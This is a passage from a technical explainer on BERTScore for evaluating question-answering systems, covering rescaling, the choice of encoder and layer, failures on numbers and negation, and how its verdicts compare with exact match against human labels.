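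With an invented baseline of 0.6, the correct answer's 0.816 becomes (0.816 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.54, and the wrong answer's 0.883 becomes 0.71, so the wrong answer still scores higher. Rescaling with a fixed baseline subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number, so it never changes the order of the scores or their correlation with human judgement.

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.6 widens the gap between the two answers from 0.067 to 0.167, because dividing by 0.4 multiplies every difference by 2.5. For the default English encoder, the example on the package page implies a baseline of about 0.83, which makes differences almost six times as large. On one set of German-to-English translations, rescaling lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.58. Rescaled scores are easier to read but contain no new information, since rescaling enlarges meaningless differences as much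 as meaningful ones. Thresholds change too, so with a baseline of 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 on raw scores accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.5 on rescaled ones.

A rescaled score of 0 is the average for random web sentences, not for wrong answers. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to open-ended questions on Reddit, the systems had raw scores of 85.3% to 86.6%, but answers paired at random with the references for other questions reached 84.2%. After rescaling, the systems scored 19.8% to 26.6% and the random pairs 13.8%. Texts from the same dataset probably share topics and style, which would lift even mismatched pairs above the baseline. *RECOM* recommends publishing the score of randomly paired answers alongside the rescaled results.

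Recalculating F1 from rescaled precision and recall gives a different number from the official F1, because the code computes F1 first and then rescales it. In the worked example, the correct answer's rescaled precision is 0.385 and its rescaled recall is 0.725. Their harmonic mean is 0.50, but the official F1 is 0.54.

### Why scores from different set-ups are not comparable

A BERTScore depends on the choices made at each step of its computation, and the choice of encoder matters most. Zhang and colleagues now support about 130 encoders. Their default for English is the large RoBERTa model, though they recommend a DeBERTa model (another successor to BERT) for the closest agreement with human ratings. For most other languages, the default is a multilingual BERT.

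Raw scores from different encoders are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues scored one system's English-to-German translations with multilingual BERT and got an average F1 of 0.867. A German-to-English system, scored with an English encoder, averaged 0.943. After rescaling, the averages were 0.656 and 0.664. These figures imply baselines of about 0.61 and 0.83, so the gap between the raw scores came mostly from the encoders. Rescaling gives unrelated sentences the same average score under both encoders, but the encoders may still deduct different amounts for a wrong word.

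To choose which layer to use, Zhang and colleagues computed BERTScore from every layer of each encoder and kept the one whose scores correlated best with human ratings of translations from a 2016 competition. The best layer was the 9th of 12 for BERT-base, the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large and the 7th of 24 for XLNet-large. Correlation with the human ratings dropped sharply in the final layers.

That pattern does not hold for every model or task. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, repeated the search on French speech transcripts, using both BERT-style encoders and large language models such as Qwen3. People judging transcripts may notice different errors from people judging translations, so the two studies need not agree. Middle layers often did best, but the final layer was best for several models, and the researchers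 found it hard to predict which layer to use for a new model. They recommend tuning the layer as part of applying the metric. A researcher who scores short answers with the default settings uses a layer that Zhang and colleagues chose for translated sentences.

There is no simple rule for choosing the encoder. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) used dozens of encoders to compute BERTScore for code comments that language models had written in five languages, then compared the scores with human labels. On average, encoders built for a particular language did about as well as multilingual ones and ones trained on code, but performance varied widely within each group. Katzy and colleagues concluded that choosing an encoder takes extensive experiments and checks against human judgement.

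Two programs can give different scores even with the same encoder and layer. Encoders add a marker to the start and end of each text, and in the original code an ordinary word can match one of these markers if nothing else is closer. The version in the speech-processing toolkit SpeechBrain (de Langen, 2024, *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore*) excludes such matches by default and turns on idf weighting, which the original leaves off. A recent reimplementation, modern-bert-score (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*), removes the markers before matching and leaves the weighting off. These details matter more for short answers than for long sentences, because each token is a larger share of the average.

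Smaller influences on the score include the library version and the tokeniser implementation. RoBERTa's tokeniser turns extra spaces into extra tokens, so a double space can change the score. With the default encoder, the original code also cuts off any text after 510 tokens, which can remove the end of a long chat reply.

The original code prints a short identifier, or hash code, that lists the encoder, layer, weighting, rescaling and software versions. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to include it in their papers. Chen and colleagues found it useful when reproducing the published correlations for BERTScore on translations, which they matched to within about 0.003. They had more trouble with two other metrics, whose designers supplied no such identifier.

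The BERTScore paper shows why the identifier is needed. Its text names a basic English BERT model as the encoder for the German-to-English scores, but the identifier in the footnote names the large RoBERTa. The scores show that the encoder was RoBERTa, because they imply a baseline of about 0.83, the same as in the package's RoBERTa example.

### What Zhang and colleagues validated it on

The main test used data from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18), which included the output of 149 translation systems in 14 language pairs, with human ratings of individual translations and whole systems. Zhang and colleagues measured Kendall's tau between the ratings of individual translations and the scores from BERTScore and BLEU. BERTScore's F1 had a higher tau than BLEU in all 14 pairs. For German to English, tau was 0.55 against 0.42 for BLEU, and for Chinese to English it was 0.26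 against 0.18. Even so, BERTScore often ordered two translations differently from people.

Correlations were much higher for whole systems, where each score is an average over many translations. These are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line. For six of the seven languages translated into English, BERTScore's F1 reached about 0.99 and BLEU reached at least 0.97, so this test separates the metrics less well. For Turkish, which had only five systems to compare, BERTScore fell to 0.50 and BLEU to 0.66.

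Zhang and colleagues then tested image captions, using human judgements of 12 systems from a 2015 competition. Recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of a system's captions that people rated at least as good as a human's, compared with 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. With idf weighting, the correlation for recall rose to 0.92. They attribute this to people preferring captions that mention the main objects in a picture. Recall reflects that preference because it falls when an item in the reference has no match in the caption.

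In a smaller experiment on shortened texts, recall also correlated better than precision with human ratings of how well the short version preserved the original's meaning (0.64 against 0.36). Precision correlated better with ratings of grammar (0.47 against 0.29). Zhang and colleagues still recommend F1 as the most reliable choice for translation, where the two texts are usually of similar length. The choice is harder in question answering, where the reference may be a single name and the answer a whole sentence.

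The last test used PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to fool metrics. The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Random guessing gets 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, BERTScore's F1 got 0.76 and BLEU got 0.71. On the PAWS pairs, BERTScore fell to 0.69 and BLEU to 0.53. BERTScore did better than the other metrics, but it still ranked a pair with different meanings above a true paraphrase about three times in ten.

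These tests did not include question answering. The closest is PAWS, which requires deciding whether two texts mean the same thing, but its texts are full sentences. The translation judges rated quality on a scale, and a translation can still be fairly good with one wrong word, while a single wrong word often makes an answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues noticed in the translation data that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors.

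Short answers also give the encoder less context. The answer "Washington" alone doesn't show whether it means a person, a city or a state. Putting the question in front of both the answer and the reference before encoding them might help. Katzy and colleagues tried something similar with code comments by adding the surrounding code to both texts. Agreement with human labels improved for some encoders and got worse for others, and the average change was zero.

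## Why a wrong answer can get a high BERTScore

In the Harvard example, the wrong answer differed from the reference by one word and still got a higher BERTScore than the correct answer. Many wrong answers are similarly close to the reference, because a system that confuses two facts often gives an answer of the right type, such as another university, year or percentage, in nearly the same words.

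### Rival answers have similar embeddings

BERT gives similar embeddings to words that fit the same gaps in a sentence. In "The surgeon graduated from Harvard ___ School", the words "Medical", "Law" and "Business" all fit. Pairs such as "Paris" and "London", "1912" and "1921", and the antonyms "increased" and "decreased" also fit many of the same gaps. A high cosine similarity therefore shows that two words could fill the same place in a sentence, which is true of rival answers as well as synonyms.

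Contextual embeddings can raise the BERTScore of a wrong answer that shares most of its wording with the reference. The years in "The bridge opened in 1912" and "The bridge opened in 1921" have the same neighbours, which makes their embeddings more similar. The different year also changes the embeddings of the words around it, so those words no longer match perfectly, but the score usually drops only slightly.

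### Averaging hides a single wrong word

Every token counts equally in plain BERTScore. Suppose an answer repeats a reference of n tokens but gets one of them wrong. If the wrong token has a cosine of s with the right one and all the others match perfectly, precision, recall and F1 are all

1 − (1 − s) / n

With s = 0.7, a three-token answer scores 0.90, a ten-token answer 0.97 and a thirty-token answer 0.99. A person would reject all three.

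Adding a word lowers BERTScore even less than replacing one. If an answer adds "not" to a ten-token reference sentence, every reference token still has its match, so recall stays at 1 and only precision falls. If the best match for "not" has a cosine of 0.6, precision is 10.6/11, or 0.964, and F1 is 0.98. A correct paraphrase whose ten tokens each match at 0.9 has an F1 of 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would accept the negated sentence and reject the paraphrase.

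### Short answers and crowded scores

When an answer is one word, its score depends on a single cosine, so no other words can raise the score if that word is wrong. But the encoder has almost no context, since "1912" and "1921" each appear only between the same start and end markers. Cosines from some large encoders are also mostly near the top of the scale, so even a poor match can score high.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, ran into this problem with short phrases. They asked AI systems to name early research directions that later became important, and compared the answers with a list that experts had checked. With RoBERTa-large and no rescaling, even unrelated phrases from AI research scored above 0.85. For two of the reference phrases, a wrong prediction from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored higher than a correct one:

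| Reference | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| long-context understanding in large language models | Long-context dependence and context window limitations (0.901) | Interpretability and mechanistic understanding deficits (0.912) |
| retrieval-augmented language models | Retrieval-augmented generation (0.896) | Program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning (0.898) |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores to shared vocabulary and phrase patterns, such as "understanding" in the first row, while the word that carries the meaning hardly affects the score. They chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so the table does not show how common it is. But another wrong match, between "LLM-based automated program repair" and "Scaling-law-guided model development", scored 0.867, against 0.920 for a near-perfect match elsewhere in the list. A threshold that accepts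 the second match and rejects the first would have to fall in the narrow range between those scores.

Texts on the same subject can score well in other fields too. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal language, unrelated sentences that shared legal vocabulary did not score 0 on any metric, including BERTScore. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that turn brain recordings into text, tested fixed outputs that did not depend on the recordings. They still got BERTScores well above zero, partly because short, common phrases fit many references.

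### Numbers

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how BERTScore changes when only a number changes. It starts with three sentences reporting that revenue increased by 3.56%, by 4% and by 40%. The 3.56% and 4% sentences score 0.9639 against each other, while the 4% and 40% sentences score 0.9764. If the reference were 4%, an answer of 40% would therefore score higher than an answer of 3.56%, even though 40% is ten times the reference and 3.56% is only 0.44 percentage points below it.

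Part of the explanation is how the tokeniser splits numbers. It splits "3.56%" into "3", ".", "56" and "%", but keeps "4" and "40" whole. The sentence with 3.56% therefore has two extra tokens, and "56" has no obvious match in the sentence with 4%. The sentences with 4% and 40% have six tokens each and differ in only one. Their score of 0.9764 means the similarities of the six tokens fall short of 1 by a total of about 0.14, so "4" and "40" must match with a cosine of roughly 0.86 or more.

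BERTScore may match "4" with "40" because both often appear before a percent sign. Huang and colleagues attribute the match to the shared digit, but this is less likely because BERT treats the two numbers as separate entries in its vocabulary and does not receive their digits. Either way, the embedding of "40" does not have to represent a quantity ten times as large as "4".

For the main experiment, they collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from social media, financial news and company filings. They changed the numbers in two ways. Random changes raised or lowered a number by varying amounts. Rule-based changes followed patterns, such as adding a decimal place (3.5 to 3.56), moving a date by some years or multiplying by ten (1,000 to 10,000). A language model screened out implausible results, which left 14,651 sets of random variants and 23,730 sets of rule-based ones. There were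 three tests:

- **Nearest or farthest.** BERTScore passes if the original sentence scores higher with the variant whose number is nearest than with the one whose number is farthest away.
- **Full ranking.** Kendall's tau measures how well BERTScore ranks all the variants of a sentence by how near their numbers are.
- **Across sentences.** The researchers take two different sentences and one variant of each. BERTScore passes if the pair with the smaller numerical change scores higher.

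They ran all three with a basic BERT model and with FinBERT, a BERT model with further training on financial documents.

| Test | BERT, random | BERT, rule-based | FinBERT, random | FinBERT, rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest or farthest (accuracy) | 92% | 83% | 92% | 84% |
| Full ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Across sentences (accuracy) | 67% | 48% | 68% | 49% |

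Guessing would get 50% on the first and third tests, so BERTScore did no better than chance across sentences with rule-based changes. The financial training made almost no difference.

The first test is the easiest because both comparisons involve the same original sentence, so most of the wording's effect on the scores cancels out. The third is closer to how researchers use a threshold, because they apply one cut-off to answers to many different questions. A metric can rank two variants of one sentence correctly even when there is no score above which answers are reliably correct.

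The 48% probably exaggerates the weakness, though, because a good metric should disagree with some of Huang and colleagues' rankings. They measure a change as the difference between the two numbers as written, without their units. A change from 3 to 6 therefore counts as smaller than one from 1,000 to 1,010. Rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion, one of their rule-based changes, would count as a difference of almost 110 although the amount is the same.

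For question answering, the more important result is how high the wrong numbers score. Comparing a 2% revenue increase with a 20% increase gives a BERTScore of 0.97. If the reference is 2%, then 5% and 20% are usually both wrong, and it matters little which is nearer.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) used synthetic financial text to test 13 widely used models that turn a whole text into a single embedding. These models also generally struggled to capture numerical detail, so the problem is not specific to BERTScore's token matching.

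### Negation and names

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested how BERTScore handles negation in machine translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. For each language, they had GPT-5.5 reverse the meaning of 705 reference translations by adding or removing a negation and changing as little else as possible. They then compared each machine translation's BERTScore against the original reference with its score against the altered one, using a large multilingual RoBERTa model.

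The altered reference gave the lower score in about 95% of cases, but the average drop was only 0.011. Scrambling letters in about 30% of the words, which leaves the text readable, lowered the score by 0.068. Comparing the BERTScores of two versions of the same text therefore usually reveals a negation. But in question answering there is only one answer to score, so a drop of 0.011 is easy to mistake for an ordinary difference in wording.

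Kim and colleagues also replaced names in the references with other names of the same type. This raised BERTScore in 95% of cases, by 0.037 on average, but it is poor evidence of how wrong names affect BERTScore, because changes in wording probably explain most of the rise. The metric chrF, which scores overlap in runs of characters from 0 to 100, rose by 43 points in the same test, more than new names alone could produce. In the paper's German example, the reference with the new name is also worded quite differently from the original.

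They did not test antonyms. The formula for a single wrong word also applies to antonyms, since "decreased" can replace "increased" without any other change to the sentence, but how much the score drops depends on the encoder.

How strongly BERTScore reacts to a change in meaning also depends on the language. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) examines similar changes to texts in Indian languages. BERTScore reacted strongly to negation in Tamil and Telugu but much less in the other languages.

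In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) show how little a reversed meaning can matter in longer texts. They collected 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and asked language models to write each conclusion from the abstracts of those studies. The models received the real abstracts in one condition and versions with the factual claims negated in another. All the models accepted the negated evidence and wrote coherent but false conclusions.

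Ha and colleagues compared the results with the published conclusions using BERTScore and the average rating of three LLM judges on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | BERTScore, true evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | LLM judges, true evidence | LLM judges, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
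| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

The judges' ratings fell to about 1 for every model. BERTScore rose slightly in five of the seven rows, stayed the same in one and fell in one, but none of these changes is larger than its margin of error. Models that wrote from memory, without any abstracts, also scored between 0.830 and 0.850. A conclusion about the right disease and treatment, written in the usual language of medical research, seems to score about 0.84 whatever the claim.

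The evidence that the judges were right is good but incomplete. On a sample of 20 meta-analyses, their ratings of conclusions from true evidence and from memory correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with the ratings of nine people with medical or biological training. Those people did not rate the conclusions from negated evidence.

### The missing question

BERTScore doesn't use the question, which often determines which word matters. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ROPES, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. The question asks which of two exercise tips, A or B, would not make a muscle bigger. The reference is "tip B", and the system answered "tip A". Only the letter matters, because the question already says that the answer is a tip. But "tip" is half of each answer, and that match raises the score.

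(Token F1 gives this wrong answer 0.66. Normalisation deletes the "A" as an article, which leaves "tip" to compare with "tip B".)

Their trial also covered two other datasets. NarrativeQA asks about the plots of books and films, and SemEval asks common-sense questions about everyday situations. SemEval was originally multiple choice, so they used the correct option as the reference and had a system write its own answers. They took 500 answers each from NarrativeQA and ROPES and 300 from SemEval, leaving out any that matched the reference exactly. Two of the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer captured the information in the reference. The table gives Spearman's rho between these ratings and each metric.

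| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore with passage and question | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Best older metric | 0.75 (METEOR) | 0.64 (METEOR) | 0.59 (token F1) |

METEOR is a 2005 translation metric that matches identical words, words with the same stem and listed synonyms. It beat BERTScore narrowly on NarrativeQA and easily on SemEval, where BERTScore had the lowest correlation of all the metrics. BERTScore also fell well behind token F1 on ROPES, where most wrong answers differ from the reference by a word or a letter. The 2019 encoders were weaker than today's, and removing the exact matches makes the task harder for every metric.

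The second row shows an early attempt to include the question. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues gave BERT the passage, question and answer as one text, then calculated BERTScore using only the embeddings of the answer's tokens. The small gains on NarrativeQA and SemEval were not statistically significant, and the correlation on ROPES fell slightly. They point out that BERT was not trained on passages, questions and answers joined together. Adding the question may also have helped little because it can change the embeddings of "tip" and "A" but not how much each token counts in the average.

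They suggested training a model for this task instead. A year later, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) published MOCHA, a collection of 40,000 human ratings of answers from six question answering datasets, and trained a metric on it. MOCHA also includes minimal pairs, pairs of answers that differ only slightly, to test whether a metric's scores reflect the difference that matters.

### Which changes help

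A larger encoder, or one with more relevant training, might separate rival words better. Encoders trained on natural language inference are an obvious choice, because a model cannot judge well whether one sentence follows from another if it ignores negation. The DeBERTa model that Zhang and colleagues recommend has had this training. However, an inference model is trained on two sentences processed together, while BERTScore encodes the answer and the reference separately, so the encoder cannot use the reference to identify which word in the answer is wrong.

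There is little evidence that a better encoder solves the problem. Financial training did not stop FinBERT from failing on numbers, but FinBERT is no larger than basic BERT. The problem also appeared in the tests on negation and short phrases, which used large RoBERTa models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a trial of a large DeBERTa model with inference training, on texts that a language model had reconstructed from another model's internal states. The rescaled scores were largely free of crowding, with the middle 90% between about 0.10 and 0.85, but reconstructions that preserved more of the original's content scored lower on average. This trial did not test question answering, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tried an inference-trained encoder on their altered sentences, so one might do better there.

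Weighting rare words more heavily makes sense for names, since a name usually appears in few references. In the ten-token example, doubling the weight of the wrong word lowers the score from 0.97 to about 0.945, which would still pass many thresholds. Idf weighting can be counterproductive for negation when references are full sentences, because "not" is then a common word and gets a low weight. Numbers that are split into tokens have a similar problem, because pieces such as "3" and "." are much more common than "3.56". Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues describe BERTScore as idf-weighted, so their poor results probably already include this weighting. *KPQA* (2020) proposes a metric for generated answers that emphasises key phrases instead of rare words, which is closer to what question answering needs.

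Another defence of BERTScore is that it suits longer answers, where the wording varies more and exact match is of little use. The NarrativeQA result gives this some support, since BERTScore did almost as well as the best metric there. So does *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, in which BERTScore had a correlation of 0.86 with an LLM judge on explanations and error corrections. But that correlation was meant to check the judge, and it does not show how well either agrees with people.

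A single mistake also lowers BERTScore less in a longer answer, as expected from the formula. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) tests whether metrics can distinguish an intact summary from a copy damaged by dropping words, shuffling them or replacing some with BERT's predictions. BERTScore did so correctly 60% of the time.

Results were worse for worked solutions to statistics problems. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had people grade five language models' solutions to 50 questions. Kendall's tau between BERTScore and the grades for correctness was 0.05, lower than BLEU's 0.11. Two LLM judges that the researchers had fine-tuned on statistics material reached 0.46 and 0.47. BERTScore's tau varied by model, from 0.34 for the basic version of Meta's LLaMA to −0.05 for the fine-tuned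 version of Mistral, so checking BERTScore only on the basic LLaMA's answers would not have shown that it fails on the fine-tuned Mistral's.

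## What it means when the two scores disagree

Once a researcher chooses a threshold, BERTScore classifies each answer as correct or incorrect, as exact match does, so every answer falls into one of four groups.

| Exact match | BERTScore | What the answer usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | The reference, perhaps with a different capital or comma |
| Accepts | Rejects | An oddity of normalisation or, under containment match, a long answer that includes the reference |
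| Rejects | Accepts | A disputed answer, which may be a paraphrase or a near miss |
| Rejects | Rejects | A wrong answer, or a correct one in very different words |

### Why the disagreement is nearly one-sided

If the answer and the reference are the same string, the encoder gives them the same embeddings. Every token then has a perfect match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1, before and after rescaling, and the answer passes any threshold.

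Under strict exact match, an answer can pass and still get a low BERTScore only if normalisation removes every difference between it and the reference. BERTScore compares the original strings, with their capitals, articles and punctuation, so "the Beatles" scores slightly below 1 against "Beatles". The score is unlikely to fall below a threshold unless the answer is very short. In a few of these cases the lower BERTScore would be justified, for example when normalisation turns "1.5 million" into "15 million" and so matches two different numbers.

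Containment match puts more answers in the second group, because a long answer can include the reference and still have low precision. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference is "1995" and an eight-word answer contains it. If the two occurrences of "1995" have a similarity of 0.9, because their contexts differ, and the other seven words have an average similarity of 0.3 to the reference, then recall is 0.9, precision is 0.375 and F1 is 0.53. With a twenty-word answer, F1 drops to 0.48, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Any encoder that gives unrelated words low similarities will produce the same effect.

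An answer that passes strict exact match should almost never fail BERTScore, so a large number of such failures suggests a problem with the set-up. Wang and colleagues scored their trained system's answers to TriviaQA questions with both metrics. Strict exact match accepted 73.5% of the answers, and BERTScore with a threshold of 0.5 accepted 56.8%, so at least 16.7% matched a reference and still failed the threshold. The most likely cause is how they built the reference text. They put the question in front of both the answer and the reference, and their notation suggests that the reference text held all of a question's reference answers together. TriviaQA often lists many names for the same thing, so an answer that gave one name would have left the others unmatched.

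### What disputed answers look like

Nearly all the disagreement that matters is in the third group. Both answers in the running example belong there at a threshold of 0.8. Exact match rejects "School of Medicine at Harvard" and "Harvard Law School", but their invented BERTScores from earlier are 0.816 and 0.883. Since the correct answer and the wrong one get the same two verdicts, a researcher cannot use the verdicts to tell them apart.

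The number of disputed answers depends on the version of exact match. Under the strict rule, most of a chat model's correct answers are either disputed or rejected by both metrics. Containment match resolves the easy disputes, so those that remain are fewer and harder.

Some disputed answers are true but missing from the reference list. One question in Badshah and Sajjad's study asks for another comic book by the writer of *Crossed*. The reference is "the Vertigo series 'Preacher'". GPT-3.5 answered *The Boys*, which the same writer, Garth Ennis, also wrote. Whether annotators mark that answer correct depends on whether they check it against the reference or the facts. With this reference, containment match would also reject "Preacher", an obviously correct answer, because it omits the words "Vertigo series".

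### A study of 7,500 answers

*DAFE*, by Badshah and Sajjad, compared both metrics with human labels on a larger scale. Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad (2025) published a later version that December as *CLEV*. The figures below are from *DAFE*.

The study used 300 questions drawn at random from each of five datasets. Two of them, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, were covered earlier. Of the others, AmbigQA collects ambiguous questions, HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. Five language models that are now old (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B) answered every question, for a total of 7,500 answers.

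Three graduate students in language processing labelled each answer as correct or incorrect without knowing which model had written it, and the majority decided. They could look up facts online, but they based their labels mainly on the reference answer. They accepted extra information if it introduced no errors, and marked an answer incorrect if it left out something essential. The annotators agreed on at least 96% of the answers for most combinations of model and dataset.

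For BERTScore, Badshah and Sajjad used a large DeBERTa encoder trained on natural language inference, with a threshold of 0.5. They state in their methods section that their "exact match" is containment match. Elsewhere they explain the results as if the metric required the answer to be identical to the reference, but this cannot be right. The metric accepted 74.3% of GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA, and strict equality would not have accepted that many because the models wrote whole sentences.

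Containment match made almost no false positives. Its acceptance rates imply that it accepted about 2,970 of the 7,500 answers, and people had rejected only 11 of those (about 0.4%). False negatives made up 17.0% to 34.7% of all answers on the four datasets other than FreshQA, depending on the model and dataset. On FreshQA, the acceptance rates imply that they made up at least 46% of answers for every model.

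BERTScore made many more false positives, which were 2.0% to 13.0% of all answers on TriviaQA, 10.7% to 21.0% on NQ-Open (the version of Natural Questions without passages) and 17.7% to 29.7% on HotpotQA. Badshah and Sajjad attribute these to related but wrong answers, an arbitrary threshold, and long replies whose extra words raise the similarity. Extra words can raise BERTScore's recall, because a longer answer gives each reference token more candidates to match, but they usually lower its precision.

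The paper reports Cohen's kappa between each score and the human labels for four models (all but DeepSeek) on four datasets (all but FreshQA). Containment match had the higher kappa in 12 of the 16 comparisons. BERTScore had the higher kappa in the other four, three on TriviaQA and one for Llama on NQ-Open. For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, containment match reached 0.604 and BERTScore 0.300. For Llama on TriviaQA, containment match reached 0.281 and BERTScore 0.564.

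### How often a disputed answer is correct

The paper doesn't report how many disputed answers were correct, but its tables give an upper bound. On HotpotQA, containment match accepted 33.7% of GPT-3.5's answers, BERTScore accepted 80.0% and people accepted 54.0%. Suppose that every answer containment match accepted was correct and that BERTScore accepted all of those too. Then

disputed answers = 80.0 − 33.7 = 46.3% of all answers

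correct answers that containment match rejected = 54.0 − 33.7 = 20.3% of all answers

Even if BERTScore accepted all of those correct answers, they would make up only 44% (20.3/46.3) of the disputed answers. If BERTScore rejected some answers that containment match accepted, the disputed group is larger and the share is lower. The few wrong answers that containment match accepts could raise this upper bound, but only by a point or two.

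On TriviaQA, exact match accepted 74.3% of answers and BERTScore accepted 95.3%, while 93.0% were judged correct. The two scores differ by 21.0 points, and exact match is 18.7 points below the share judged correct, so up to 89% (18.7/21.0) of the disputed answers could be correct.

The kappas narrow these bounds. Chance agreement depends only on the two acceptance rates, so anyone who has the rates and the kappa can work back to the number of mistakes. For BERTScore and GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA:

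chance agreement = 0.80 × 0.54 + 0.20 × 0.46 = 0.524

observed agreement = 0.524 + 0.300 × (1 − 0.524) = 0.667

BERTScore agreed with people on 200 of the 300 answers and made 100 mistakes. It accepted 240 answers and people accepted 162, so it made 78 more false positives than false negatives. It must therefore have made 89 false positives and 11 false negatives. This matches the paper's highest false-positive rate on HotpotQA, which is 29.7%, or 89 of 300.

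By the same method, containment match made 61 mistakes, all false negatives. Since it accepted no wrong answers, all 89 of BERTScore's false positives were disputed. The number of correct disputed answers depends on how containment match scored the 11 correct answers that BERTScore rejected. If containment match rejected all 11, then 50 of 139 disputed answers were correct (36%). If it accepted all 11, then 61 of 150 were correct (41%).

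The next table gives GPT-3.5's results on all four datasets, in per cent. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates and kappas.

| Dataset | Accepted by containment match / BERTScore / people | Correct among all answers that containment match rejected | Disputed answers that were correct, upper bound from the rates | Disputed answers that were correct, range from the kappas |
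|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 49.7 / 78.0 / 71.7 | 44 | 78 | 39–56 |
| HotpotQA | 33.7 / 80.0 / 54.0 | 31 | 44 | 36–41 |
| NQ-Open | 36.3 / 74.0 / 65.3 | 46 | 77 | 45–59 |
| TriviaQA | 74.3 / 95.3 / 93.0 | 74 | 89 | 78–81 |

The upper bound from the rates can be far too high. On AmbigQA it is 78%, but at most 56% of the disputed answers were correct. The gap arises because BERTScore rejected 33 correct answers and accepted 52 wrong ones, and these mistakes partly cancel in its acceptance rate.

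The third column shows the share of rejected answers that a researcher would expect to be correct before looking at BERTScore. Of the HotpotQA answers that containment match rejected, 31% were correct. Among those that BERTScore accepted, 36% to 41% were correct, so a high BERTScore raised the share by 5 to 10 points. On TriviaQA it raised the share by 4 to 7 points. On AmbigQA and NQ-Open, the ranges are too wide to show that it raised the share at all.

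BERTScore added so little because it accepted 61% to 67% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on every dataset. The published false-positive rates are much lower on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA mainly because GPT-3.5 gave only 21 wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with 138 on HotpotQA. How likely a disputed answer is to be correct therefore depends more on how often the system is right than on the BERTScore.

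Llama's wrong answers were easier to detect, with BERTScore accepting between 32% and 43% of them. On TriviaQA, about 90% of Llama's disputed answers were correct. BERTScore was therefore more useful for judging Llama's answers than another model's, even with the same encoder and threshold. The paper doesn't explain why.

The counts also explain the reversal in kappa. For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, containment match made 61 mistakes and BERTScore made 100. For Llama on TriviaQA, containment match again made 61 mistakes, all correct answers that it rejected, while BERTScore made 14. People accepted 284 of Llama's 300 answers, so a lenient metric could wrongly accept at most 16.

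A researcher who has to give all disputed answers the same verdict should therefore count them as wrong on HotpotQA and correct on TriviaQA. For GPT-3.5, counting every disputed answer as correct would have raised the number of mistakes from 61 to between 89 and 100 on HotpotQA, but lowered it from 58 to between 14 and 22 on TriviaQA.

### How the threshold moves answers

The threshold affects only BERTScore's verdict, not exact match's. If BERTScore accepts an answer that exact match rejects, raising the threshold can make both metrics reject it. Raising the threshold can also make BERTScore reject a long answer that containment match accepts. Lowering it has the opposite effect, and at the lowest possible threshold the two metrics disagree on every answer that exact match rejects.

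In the Harvard example, exact match and BERTScore disagree on both answers at a BERTScore threshold of 0.80. At 0.85, they disagree only on "Harvard Law School", because both now reject the correct answer. At 0.90, both metrics reject both answers. The wrong answer has the higher BERTScore, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5, which they considered the most natural choice, while Badshah and Sajjad admit that theirs was arbitrary. How strict this threshold is depends on whether the scores are rescaled. With the default English encoder, unrelated sentences average about 0.83 before rescaling, so a raw threshold of 0.5 would accept nearly everything. After rescaling, 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.915. Wang and colleagues found that results on many of their datasets were highly sensitive to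 the threshold.

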